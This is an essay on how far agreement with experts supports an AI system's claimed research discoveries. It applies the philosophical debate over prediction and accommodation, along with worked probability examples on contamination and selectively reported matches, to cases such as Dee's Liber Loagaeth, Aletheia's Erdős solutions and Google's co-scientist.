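# How to judge whether an AI system has made a discovery when agreement with experts is the only check

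## What is being judged, and the dispute over prediction and accommodation

Artificial intelligence systems now propose answers to research questions in fields from mathematics to the history of magic. Some of those answers have an independent check, a test that does not rely on expert opinion, such as an experiment, a proof that a computer can verify, or a later event. For the rest, the only evidence that the system is right is that experts agree with the answer, or that the system's other answers match what experts already knew. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1840s over whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author built it to fit, and their dispute bears on how strongly such agreement supports an answer.

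*AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) gives a good example of an answer without a check. Breen, a historian, had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra study the *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee produced with Edward Kelley, a "scryer" who claimed to receive messages from angels. Dee believed the book was divine revelation written in code. Astra concluded that there is no code and that the book is almost entirely nonsense syllables. It also compared how often characters repeat with the dates in Dee's diary, and inferred that Kelley grew lazy after a certain point and began to repeat himself. Breen thinks the verdict makes sense, given that Kelley was pretty clearly a charlatan.

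Anyone can check Astra's count of the repeated characters, but the conclusion that the text is nonsense is harder to test. A successful decipherment would refute it, but neither the lack of one nor any experiment can establish that the text means nothing. The only other support for the conclusion is a historian's judgement, which rests on an opinion of Kelley that a well-read person could have held before Astra counted anything.

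A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical argument, can be verified without expert opinion. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its axioms.

Breen suspects that this difference is a large part of why AI has advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities. One system can also involve both kinds of check. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes Pensatura, a prototype that develops philosophical arguments and uses Lean to check the ones it has formalised. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers still have to judge whether the premises are true, usually through peer review. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that AI-written articles have already appeared in peer-reviewed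 journals. AI-written referee reports have appeared too, which makes it less clear whose approval an acceptance expresses.

### What "credit" can mean

Suppose Breen is inclined to credit Astra for its answer about Dee's book. He could mean that the answer is true. He could mean that the system is reliable on such questions, meaning that its method will probably give a true answer to the next one too. Or he could mean that the finding originated with the system rather than with its makers, its user or the books it learned from.

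Whether an answer is true, whether the system is reliable, and whether the system originated the answer are separate questions. A coin toss can give a true answer without being a reliable method, and a reliable system can still be wrong about Dee. A system that copies a true answer from a forgotten monograph has not originated it. When expert agreement is the only check, truth and reliability are the main questions, because both are about evidence and agreement is a kind of evidence. Origination depends largely on what it takes to be a discoverer.

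Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that people can properly credit AI systems with discoveries. Their opponents, whom they call Cognitivists, hold that a discoverer must exercise certain mental capacities. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, for example, requires that a finding express the finder's competence in the field and that the finder have some reflective insight into that competence. This requirement fits some cases well. The palaeontologists who spent years searching the Canadian Arctic for a link between fish and land animals discovered *Tiktaalik*. The farmers who struck fragments of the Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 seem only to have stumbled on it.

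Duede and Friedman reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed recurring "scruff" on the chart recorder of a radio telescope. She could not explain it or say why it mattered, and others had to tell her afterwards what she had found, yet it would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar. For Duede and Friedman, a discoverer is anyone who reveals or bridges a gap in what is known. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, and the *Tiktaalik* team bridged one that biologists had already identified, but the farmers did neither.

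Duede and Friedman's main AI case is also a bridge. The problem is to pack items of different sizes, arriving one at a time, into as few bins as possible. Researchers had a language model write candidate packing rules as code, while a separate program ran and scored each rule. After roughly a million rounds, the process produced a new rule, which packs bins tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman say the human researchers could not have found it alone. They also address an objection they have heard from working scientists, that a discoverer needs a certain standing in the scientific community. They grant that present systems mostly lack this standing, but they regard that as a social fact that could change and see little reason to withhold it for long. They do not think any of this makes an AI system a scientist or a candidate for a prize.

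The Bell Burnell example seems weaker than they make it. A student who knows a telescope's output well enough to see that one trace is unlike all the others has some competence in the field, and a Cognitivist could say that was enough. The account is still useful because it shows that origination depends on success, since a false answer doesn't bridge a gap. In the packing case, the scoring program could show that the new rule worked. There is no such check for Dee's book, so nobody can settle who deserves the credit until somebody has grounds for thinking the answer is right.

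### Whewell against Mill

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the older dispute to a quarrel over the "method of hypothesis" in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Scientists who used the method proposed things nobody could observe and defended them by arguing that they accounted for the phenomena. Critics objected that one can adjust a hypothesis to fit any data.

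The objection is as good now as it was then. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports on Siva Raj, an independent data scientist who announced in November 2026 that he had used the AI assistant Claude to read most of the inscriptions of the ancient Indus civilisation. The inscriptions are typically about five signs long, no bilingual text exists to serve as a key, and nobody knows what language the Indus people spoke. Claude interpreted the signs, translated them into words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and assessed which language had proper names that best fitted the seals. Tamil came out ahead, and Raj and his collaborator also ran scrambled seals as a control. Then Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, put Japanese through the same code and got a reading of the same seal. If the procedure can find a fit in Japanese, the fit with Tamil is much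 less impressive. (Indian officials have offered a million dollars to whoever deciphers the script to the satisfaction of archaeologists, so expert agreement is the official test.)

William Whewell, the English philosopher and historian of science, used prediction to tell a good hypothesis from one that its author had merely adjusted. In his view, luck could not explain how a theory came to foretell something surprising, so the theory must be true. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He wrote that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should value them so highly. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, place Leibniz and Duhem on Whewell's side and Keynes on Mill's. Keynes thought the advantage of prediction really comes from the reasons a theorist had beforehand.

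Whewell's "must be true" is too strong, since false theories have made striking predictions. Philosophers cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe, as one example. The comparative view that survives, now called predictivism, is that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

Douglas and Magnus illustrate the intuition behind this with a story about a cheat. One scientist uses her theory to make a prediction, tests it and succeeds. Another collects evidence and then changes her theory to fit it. A third, the cheat, secretly collects evidence and fits her theory to it, then announces the same evidence as a successful prediction. Most people feel that the cheat has claimed more support for her theory than she has. If Mill is right, it is hard to say what she has gained by lying. An AI system that is given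 a test question whose answer was in its training material is in much the same position as the cheat, though nobody need have intended to deceive.

### What counts as a prediction

The usual definitions of prediction and accommodation depend on what the theory was designed to do. On the philosopher Roger White's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist accommodates a datum when she designed her theory to entail it, and predicts the datum when her theory entails it but she did not design it to. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, makes the same distinction but prefers "fits" to "entails", because a statistical hypothesis may only make the data probable. Prediction in this sense need not concern the future, and the term is narrower than in machine learning, where any output of a model is a prediction.

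Earlier writers, including the philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, counted evidence as novel if nobody knew of it when the theorist constructed the theory. This is called temporal novelty, and the orbit of Mercury is a problem case for it. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, shifts a little with each orbit, and astronomers had known since the mid-nineteenth century that Newton's theory did not account for the whole shift. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, accounted for all of it. The shift was not temporally novel, because astronomers had known of it for decades. But on the usual telling, Einstein did not use it in constructing his theory, and it is hard to see why the age of a fact should matter if the fact played no part in the work.

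In the 1970s philosophers moved to use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, however long people had known it. By this standard, Mercury's orbit counts as a prediction of general relativity. Use-novelty depends on the theory, so the same orbit can be an accommodation for a rival. One such rival keeps Newton's theory and supposes that the sun is slightly flattened, by whatever amount gives the right shift in the orbit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* takes this example from the philosopher Colin Howson.

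Douglas and Magnus point out that this improvement is harder to apply, because it is fairly easy to find out when a fact became known but much harder to find out whether somebody used it. Historians still disagree about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit in developing general relativity. A theorist who knew of a result may also have shaped a theory to fit it without noticing. For a related reason, some philosophers object to the whole idea. They think a theory's standing should not depend on what its author was thinking.

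Evidence about an AI system can also be old. An answer that historians have known for a century is use-novel evidence about the system if neither the answer nor anything that reveals it was in the material the system learned from or could look up. The complaint about what was in the author's head is much weaker here, because the question is what was in that material, though this can be very hard to establish in practice.

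### Why prediction might matter

Predictivists disagree about what makes prediction better. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, so the same evidence supports the same theory more strongly if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it. Weak predictivism holds that successful prediction is a sign of something else that counts in the theory's favour. One candidate, proposed by the philosopher Patrick Maher, is that the theorist has a reliable method. If someone correctly predicts ninety-nine coin tosses, we suspect that she has a way of knowing the results in advance, and we take her prediction of the hundredth seriously. Someone who recites the ninety-nine results after watching the tosses gives us no such reason to trust her next prediction.

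Strong predictivism has been much criticized. Dellsén argues that it gives a rather mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came into existence, which no current account of justification has room for. White defends a version of it, arguing that even fully informed scientists cannot see directly how reliable their own ways of reaching theories are, so a successful prediction still gives them evidence of that reliability. Weak predictivism is much more widely accepted, and White calls it uncontroversial.

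The weak view is enough for judging an AI system, because we want to know, among other things, how reliable the system is, and the match matters as a symptom of that reliability. But a match can mislead, as in Dellsén's example of a hypothesis that we already know came from a random process. If the hypothesis then fits new data, we have no more reason to think the process is reliable.

### Three explanations of a match

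White argues that we need to explain why a theorist picked a theory that entails the datum. The entailment itself is a fact of logic and holds regardless of who proposed the theory or why. She may have designed the theory to entail the datum, or her way of choosing theories may be, in White's phrase, "reliably aimed at the truth". If she designed it to fit, her success is no evidence that her way of choosing theories is reliable. Maher's coin-toss example adds the remaining possibility, that she was lucky.

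Applied to an AI system, this gives three possible explanations for a match, meaning any case where the system's answer agrees with what experts hold or already knew. The system may have already had the answer, from its training or from something it could look up, it may have reached the answer by a reliable method of its own, or it may have been lucky.

All three are possible for Dee's book. Doubts about Kelley are easy to find in print, and a system that had absorbed them would be biased towards answering "nonsense" before it examined any pages. The character counts, however, look like the start of an independent analysis. With roughly two possible answers, code or no code, a guess would also agree with the historian about half the time.

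If the system already had the answer, the match is poor evidence of how it would do on a question nobody has answered, though the answer may still be true. This case also differs from the philosophers' examples because the system's answer is compared with an opinion, whereas Mercury's orbit was an observed fact. Where the experts are wrong, a system that has learned their views will match them better than one with a more reliable way of finding the answer.

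Choosing between the explanations can be difficult even when the answer is beyond doubt. Breen also discusses an Enigma message of 10 July 1941 that had resisted decipherment until Astra broke it. Readable German is a good independent check on a decryption. But Frode Weierud, the cryptology researcher whose website lists the messages, is still working through Astra's logs to see how the model did it. The model appears to have come across a note on his site about message collections in the German federal archive, some of them in clear text. Astra's output cites the archive's file references correctly and mentions a private collection. The files are not on Weierud's site, and he does not know where the model found them.

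## How much a match should raise confidence in the system

The less likely a match would be if the system's method were no good, the more it should raise our confidence in the system. Maher's coin-toss example is useful here because everybody in it knows who had seen the results.

### Ninety-nine tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes two experiments with a coin that seems normal. In the first, a subject watches 99 tosses, which fall in no apparent order, writes down the results, and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. In the second, a subject writes down all 100 results before the first toss. Her first 99 predictions turn out to be correct, and she too has heads for the hundredth. The people Maher talked to gave heads on the hundredth toss a probability of around a half in the first experiment and near one in the second.

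Both subjects have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. The difference lies in what each record shows about the subject's method. To keep the mathematics short, Maher supposes that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. Let p be the probability, before any tosses, that the predictor's method is reliable. If it is, she is certain to get all 99 right. If she is guessing, her chance of getting them all right is (1/2)^99, or about 1.6 × 10^-30. Once she has succeeded, the odds of a reliable method against a lucky guess are

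p : (1 − p) × (1/2)^99

Even if p is only one in a billion, these odds are about 6 × 10^20 to 1 in favour of reliability. A sceptic would have to start with p below about 10^-30 to conclude that luck is more likely.

The reciter would have read back his 99 results correctly whether or not he could foresee the next one, so his record is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore 1. This means p stays at one in a billion, and the chance of heads on the last toss is still almost exactly a half.

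Shorter records of correct predictions raise confidence less. If p, the initial probability that the method is reliable, is one in a million, ten correct predictions raise that probability to only about 0.1%, twenty to about 51%, and thirty to 99.9%.

Hudson (2006) points out in *Howson on Novel Prediction* that prediction also loses its advantage when p is high. If we were already 95% sure that the reciter could foresee tosses, we would give heads a 97.5% chance after his recital, and a successful prediction could add at most 2.5 points to that. Similarly, one more match adds little to our confidence in a system with a long, well-checked record, though it can add a great deal for an untested one.

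Maher thinks chemists reasoned like this about Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1871 Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to describe three elements that nobody had found. Chemists had little respect for this kind of pattern-hunting. When John Newlands presented a pattern in 1866, someone asked whether he had thought of putting the elements in alphabetical order. After other chemists found two of Mendeleev's three elements, confidence in his prediction of the third rose sharply. The table already covered 62 elements, so two more were a small addition to the evidence. Maher concludes that the discoveries impressed chemists because Mendeleev had predicted them, which suggested that his method was good.

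Douglas and Magnus report, however, that it remains unclear whether the discovery of the new elements persuaded chemists more than the periodic table's fit with facts they already knew. The coin argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns how a successful prediction should change our confidence.

### The archer

White's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, explains why the reciter's record is no evidence of skill. He compares a theorist to an archer aiming at the truth. An arrow in the bull's-eye is normally a reason to think well of the archer's aim, but not if she walked up to the target and pushed the arrow in by hand. We would then need other evidence to tell whether she is a good shot.

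If a theorist designs her theory to imply a particular observation, the match doesn't show that she is good at finding true theories, because the theory would have matched however bad she was at it.

White's argument gives a clear answer when we know whether this happened. With an AI system we often don't know, so we have to weigh the possibilities.

### Three explanations with numbers

Suppose a system names the author of an anonymous pamphlet, and its answer matches the one specialists accept. With about a hundred plausible candidates, a random guess would match about 1% of the time. A system that already had the specialists' answer and repeated it would match every time. A system with a reliable method of its own would match, say, 80% of the time, allowing for mistakes by the system and the specialists.

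We also need a probability for each explanation before the match. If the attribution appears in a few specialist articles that may have been in the training material, we might give prior access 30%, a reliable method 20% and guessing 50%. If the attribution instead exists only in an unpublished catalogue, prior access falls to 2%. The other two explanations keep the same ratio to each other, which gives 28% for a reliable method and 70% for guessing.

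Each explanation's probability after the match is its starting probability times the chance of a match under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products across all the explanations. For the published attribution, the products are 0.30, 0.16 and 0.005, which add up to 0.465.

| Explanation | Chance of a match | Published: before | Published: after | Unpublished: before | Unpublished: after |
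|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already had the answer | 1 | 30% | 65% | 2% | 8% |
| Reliable method | 0.8 | 20% | 34% | 28% | 89% |
| Guessing | 0.01 | 50% | 1% | 70% | 3% |

The match almost rules out guessing in both cases. It barely helps to distinguish a reliable method from prior access, and it slightly favours access, because a system that already has the answer matches every time and a reliable one matches four times in five. If the starting probabilities of reliability and guessing stay in the same ratio, the starting probability of access must be below about 18% for reliability to be more likely than not after a match.

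More matches of the same kind don't raise confidence in the system. Suppose it attributes ten pamphlets, all ten answers match, and the same explanation holds for all ten. With the starting probabilities for the published attribution, the probability that the system had access to the answers rises to about 93%, and the probability that it is reliable falls to about 7%, below its starting value, because a reliable system would probably have made a mistake or two in ten attributions. On these numbers, a single miss would rule out access to all ten answers, though a real system can have seen an answer and still fail to reproduce it.

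To tell whether a match reflects access or reliability, investigators need to know what the system could have drawn on, which they can sometimes learn by searching its training text or its logs. If they find the attribution there, the match should neither raise nor lower our opinion of the system's ability to attribute pamphlets. The system could have taken the answer from that source, but it might also have been able to work out the author without it.

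The match rules out guessing only because a guess was unlikely to succeed. A guess about Dee's book had roughly an even chance of matching. If a guess in the unpublished case had a 0.5 chance of matching instead of 0.01, the match would raise confidence that the system is reliable from 28% to only about 38%.

### Many tries, one reported match

Barnes opens *The Paradox of Predictivism* with someone who has inherited a small fortune and has to choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain how prices moved over the past five years, but most people would choose the one who gave his explanation before the five years began.

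Trusting an adviser who has correctly predicted the market's direction five years in a row is sensible if he is one of only two advisers. But if a thousand advisers each guess at random whether the market will rise or fall in each of five years, about 31 will get all five right, and a client who meets only one of those 31 will think he has found an expert.

The same thing can happen with one AI system and a patient user. Suppose the system guesses a hypothesis for each of 50 separate questions, and each guess has a 1% chance of matching what experts hold. The chance that none of them matches is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one match is about 39%. If the user reports one match and leaves out the rest, they could have made such a report about 39% of the time with a system that only guesses.

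A reliable system would almost certainly have produced at least one match too, but the probability of that cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio for reliability over guessing is at most 1 divided by 0.39, or about 2.5. For a single attempt, the ratio was 0.8 divided by 0.01, or 80. With a ratio of 2.5, the match in the unpublished case would leave the probability that the system is reliable at about 49% instead of 89%.

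The full record would be much more informative. If experts checked all 50 hypotheses and found one match and 49 misses, that result would be close to what guessing produces and almost impossible for a system that matches four times in five. So the user who reports only the match leaves out strong evidence against the system, and readers see only weak evidence for it.

Researchers make this mistake without AI too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but it compared so many pairs that some were likely to turn up by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a hypothesis picked this way has not passed a severe test, meaning a test it would probably have failed if it were false.

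Howson's *Reply to Hudson* (2007) gives an extreme example. If enough computers print different sequences of ones and zeros, one is certain to match all 99 of Maher's coin tosses, even though it has no reliable method for predicting them. Printing every possible sequence would take about 6 × 10^29 computers.

Maher also recognises that the choice of what to run can make his argument fail. He imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin in advance and asks for a recital only if the hundredth toss was heads. Anyone who knows this should be more confident of heads after a recital than after 99 correct predictions by a subject known to be guessing. A company that chooses which of its system's answers to show experts may likewise reveal information by that choice.

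Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, applies the point about many tries to science as a whole. He builds on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's idea that scientific theories look successful because they have survived a Darwinian competition. When many people make many attempts over a long time, some theory is likely to predict something new even if the theory is false. Syrjänen concludes that prediction has at most a modest advantage over accommodation (fitting a theory to data already known), and only in limited circumstances.

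A match seems to justify more confidence when somebody can count the attempts. Mendeleev named three elements in his 1871 paper and described their properties in detail, and chemists eventually found all three. An AI system, however, can easily attempt a question fifty times, and different people may be putting the same question to several systems without knowing about each other. A match is much stronger evidence if the user fixed the question and the number of attempts beforehand.

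### Lange's alternating coin

The philosopher Marc Lange doubts that the coin example is about prediction. In his version, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. As before, one subject predicts the tosses and another watches them, and both expect the pattern to continue. We are now about equally confident in their calls for the hundredth toss, even though only one of them predicted the first 99.

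Lange's explanation uses Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims in which establishing one doesn't make the others more credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example combines the claims that the sun consists of helium, that a certain date is a Thursday and that 17 is prime. The reciter's irregular sequence looks like such a string, so 99 correct entries are no reason to believe the hundredth. If somebody predicts the irregular sequence, we suspect that its entries are connected after all. Anybody can see the connection in the alternating sequence, so it no longer matters who predicted what.

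Maher's own algebra already allows for this. Let r be the probability, after the 99 tosses, that the subject's method is reliable, and let d be the probability that the next call is right if the method is not. The overall probability that the next call is right is

r + d × (1 − r)

For the irregular sequence, d is 0.5, so increasing r from near 0 to near 1 raises the total from about 0.5 to almost 1. For the alternating sequence, d is already close to 1. If d is 0.99, increasing r from 0 to 1 adds only one percentage point.

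The value of d should be high even though the coin seemed normal. A coin rigged to alternate is improbable, but it explains 99 alternating tosses better than a fair coin does. Keynes (1921) makes a similar argument in *A Treatise on Probability* about a penny that falls heads 999 times running. He says it becomes reasonable to put the chance of another head at much more than a half, because a conjurer's penny is improbable, but not nearly as improbable as a fair penny that behaves like this. Keynes makes the same comparison as Maher, but about the coin instead of the subject.

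Lange is right that prediction makes little difference to our confidence about the hundredth toss in his case, but it can make a large difference to what we think of the subjects. The one who predicted the alternation apparently knew something about the coin before there was a pattern to see, while the other only had to notice the pattern. If both had to call a different coin next, it would make sense to bet on the predictor.

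John Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), arguing that Lange's diagnosis fails. He doesn't side with Maher either, and regards Maher's account as a less than optimal version of his own. Worrall thinks that how the evidence bears on the core of a theory matters, and that the order in which theory and evidence arrived doesn't matter in itself.

Restoring a missing word in a formulaic inscription is something like Lange's coin case. Anyone who has seen the formula a few times can fill the gap, so an AI system's restoration is probably right whether or not the system had seen the answer. Because the gap is so easy to fill, a match is poor evidence of how well the system would restore a damaged private letter.

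### The objection from prior support

Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, which makes it better supported than a hypothesis made up to fit the data. If she was only guessing, Keynes thought that making the guess first added no support. People notice that predicted hypotheses tend to be better supported and wrongly credit the timing.

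Howson expressed this in terms of probabilities. Suppose two rival frameworks each start with a probability of 10%. The first entails the observed result. The second has an adjustable quantity with ten equally likely settings, only one of which gives the result, and its author chooses that setting after seeing the data. The second framework with that setting had a starting probability of only 1%. Since it and the first framework both entail the result, the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the first remains ten times as probable.

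The advantage can also go the other way. If the adjustable framework had started at 50% and its rival at 1%, the adjusted version would end up five times more probable than the hypothesis that predicted the result. (Howson does not think that evidence used to build a hypothesis is worthless, and gives the example of estimating the contents of an urn from the balls one has taken out.)

Keynes and Howson are right about many scientific cases, but unequal support for the hypotheses cannot explain Maher's coin example. The reciter and the predictor assert the same 100 results, and before the tosses nobody had any reason to favour that sequence. The predictor's success raises the probability that she has a reliable method. Barnes makes a related reply to Keynes, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He agrees that a predictor has reasons for her theory, but other people may not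 know how good those reasons are. A successful prediction supports her reasons as well as her theory, which an accommodation does not do.

Howson and Franklin (1991), in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, deny that Maher's arguments support predictivism. As Hudson reports, they accept that the predictor's record is better evidence in the coin case, but they don't think science works like the coin case. They imagine a Mendeleev who publishes his table after chemists have found the new elements, and who later reveals that he had worked it out before the elements were found. They think this should make no difference, because the table and the facts about the elements are the same.

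Hudson replies that a predictivist can accept this, because the new elements would still be use-novel evidence if Mendeleev did not use them to build the table.

Whether or not Howson and Franklin are right about Mendeleev, judging an AI system is more like judging the people who predicted the coin tosses than judging the periodic table. Chemists could examine the table itself and decide how plausible it was. When we ask whether an AI system is reliable, we are testing whatever produces the answers, and the reasons behind an answer may be hard to examine. Howson himself represents the person predicting the tosses abstractly, as an input-output device.

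Keynes's warning still applies to the answer itself. A historian who thought Kelley a charlatan had good reason to expect Dee's book to be nonsense before Astra looked at it. If he is now 90% sure it is nonsense, most of that confidence may come from his earlier opinion. He would count that opinion twice if he took Astra's agreement with it as proof that Astra is reliable, and then used that reliability as a further reason to believe the verdict.

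## Finding out whether the system already had the answer

In the pamphlet example, the strength of a match as evidence depended mostly on how likely the system was to already have the answer. Machine-learning researchers call this problem contamination. It occurs when the material a system learned from or could look up contains the test answers or information that reveals them. Investigators can often estimate how likely contamination is by checking the system's possible sources in order.

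The first step is to search the training data for the answer, which anyone can do if the developer has published the data. Otherwise, outsiders have to rely on dates. If the answer was first printed after the training data's cutoff, the system can't have learned it from the printed version, though a thesis, preprint or conference talk containing it may have been online earlier.

The system may also have looked up the answer while it worked. Many current systems can search the web, so a training cutoff before the answer was published is weak evidence that the system didn't have it, unless somebody also turned search off or logged the pages the system opened.

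The prompt is easier to check because the user wrote it. A user who knows the answer may give it away without meaning to, by mentioning the facts that turned out to matter and leaving out the dead ends.

The slowest part is reading the earlier literature. Investigators need a specialist to identify the decisive step, the one the experts were missing, and find out whether anybody had published it in different words.

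### Why a text search isn't enough

A search for exact text will find a copied page but miss the same idea in different notation or another language. It will also miss a general theorem that has the answer as a special case.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from mathematics. The team ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia solved problem 1089, and the team later found the answer in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. The mathematicians who wrote that paper seemed unaware that they had resolved an Erdős problem, so searching for the problem by name would not have turned it up. Aletheia also found a counterexample to problem 397, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 test for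 choosing China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Problem 707 is a similar case, though AI had no part in finding its solution. In 1947, Marshall Hall published in passing an example that disproves it, decades before anybody posed the problem.

Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not taken its rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones. They add that it could still have picked up a solution from an intermediate source or during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Logs can show which pages a system opened during a run, but not necessarily the source of what it learned in training.

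In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue that even a question that is certainly absent from the training data may not be new in the sense that matters. They trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer metastases in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They tested it on unseen slides from that hospital and from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second. A search of the training data would have found none of the test images, but Pizzochero and Ratti think most successful outputs of such models have a strong element of accommodation, because the new images share patterns with the training images.

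This seems to stretch "accommodation" too far for judging reliability. A pathologist who recognises a metastasis on a new slide also uses patterns she learned from old slides, and nobody would say she already had the answer. But they are right that access comes in degrees, and that showing the exact item was absent doesn't settle whether the system already had the answer.

### Taking the names away

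Another approach is to disguise the question so that memory is less useful. The paper *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tried this on a small OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. The model was given two rival accounts and had to identify the reinterpretation, meaning roughly the one that revised the concepts of the older description. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether.

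Three of the five episodes came from the history of physics, and the researchers constructed the other two as controls. The model received each episode twelve times in each of three conditions, with the two accounts in random order, so guessing would score 50%. In the first condition, everything had its usual name. In the second, arbitrary labels replaced the names, but the model still received statistics on how well each account fitted the data. The third kept the arbitrary labels and removed the statistics.

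| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that the model behaved "as though recalling rather than judging" on these episodes. It says relativity was the exception because its formula is recognisable whatever letters are used. So a good score on disguised questions doesn't rule out recall either, because the disguise may have failed.

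The constructed controls make the main conclusion doubtful. The model can hardly have been recalling the history of cases that the researchers had made up, yet disguising the names lowered its score on them from 83% to 25%. On quasicrystals and dark energy combined, where there was a history to recall, its score fell less, from 83% to 46%. A likely reason for the drops is that names carry information that a model can legitimately use. Replacing "dust" with an arbitrary label, for example, removes a clue about how the thing behaves. The paper notes that changing names is known to affect models' accuracy even on school arithmetic.

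The drop does show that the model's good score depended on the names, so the 87% shouldn't be taken as a sign of how it would do on an unfamiliar case. The study is too small to show how much of the drop came from the model no longer recalling the answers and how much from the task being harder. The 60 trials in each condition are twelve repeats of only five questions, all put to one model, and the paper doesn't claim that the result holds beyond them. The overall 48% is also a little misleading, since it combines a perfect score on relativity with about 35% on everything else.

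A larger study could match many real episodes with invented ones of similar difficulty and disguise both in the same way. If the disguise lowered the model's performance more on the real episodes than on the invented ones, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the model had relied on recall.

Some questions can't be disguised. For example, if an attribution rests on a pamphlet's style, rewriting the pamphlet to hide where it came from destroys the evidence.

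### Google's co-scientist and the phage satellites

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which determines which bacteria it can enter. José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London studies satellites, pieces of DNA that use phages to spread. One family of satellites, the cf-PICIs, makes its own heads but no tails. Its members are found in many bacterial species, which was puzzling because a given tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria. The laboratory eventually found that infected cells release these heads without tails, and that the heads pick up free tails from various phages outside the cell.

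Before this was published, Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa put the question to Google's AI co-scientist. In this system, several agents built on Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so reach more hosts. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, say that the system took two days and that the hypothesis "precisely matched" the laboratory's discovery.

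The system almost certainly had no access to the finished answer. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Costa says the laboratory kept the manuscript secret because it wanted to file a patent. The system could search the web, but the manuscript wasn't online. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his research, and Google said no, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

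Accounts differ on what the prompt contained. Gottweis and colleagues say the system had "only minimal background information". Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that it had the research question, an introduction and a list of references. That seems more than minimal, since a reference list from people who know the answer shows which papers matter.

However, the researchers ran a useful control, according to *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a blog post on microbial ecology. They gave the same, already public information to seven other systems, including OpenAI's deep research and DeepSeek-R1, and none suggested an interaction between heads and tails. If the prompt had simply given the answer away, some of them should have found it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the co-scientist ran for days and the others for minutes.

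The strongest objection rests on the laboratory's earlier work. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that cf-PICIs need only phage tails to form infective particles, and that they occur in very different groups of bacteria. Critics said that the researchers had supplied this paper to the system. At the time of the paper, the laboratory thought the tails had to come from phages in the same cell, so the decisive step was to see that other phages could supply them.

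Penadés acknowledges in the interview that this step was short, saying that "everything was there". Biologists had known for years that a phage's tail determines its host, and for decades that heads and tails from different defective phages will combine in a test tube. His team missed the answer because they assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is already a complete particle.

He also says the system didn't propose that the heads leave the cell without tails and meet the tails outside, which was a large part of the discovery. When the researchers asked in a second round how the interaction could happen, "the reply was crap", so "precisely matched" is too generous. The system did recommend studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector, which the laboratory already knew determine which tails a head can bind. It also suggested another way for the satellites to spread, which the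 laboratory has begun to investigate.

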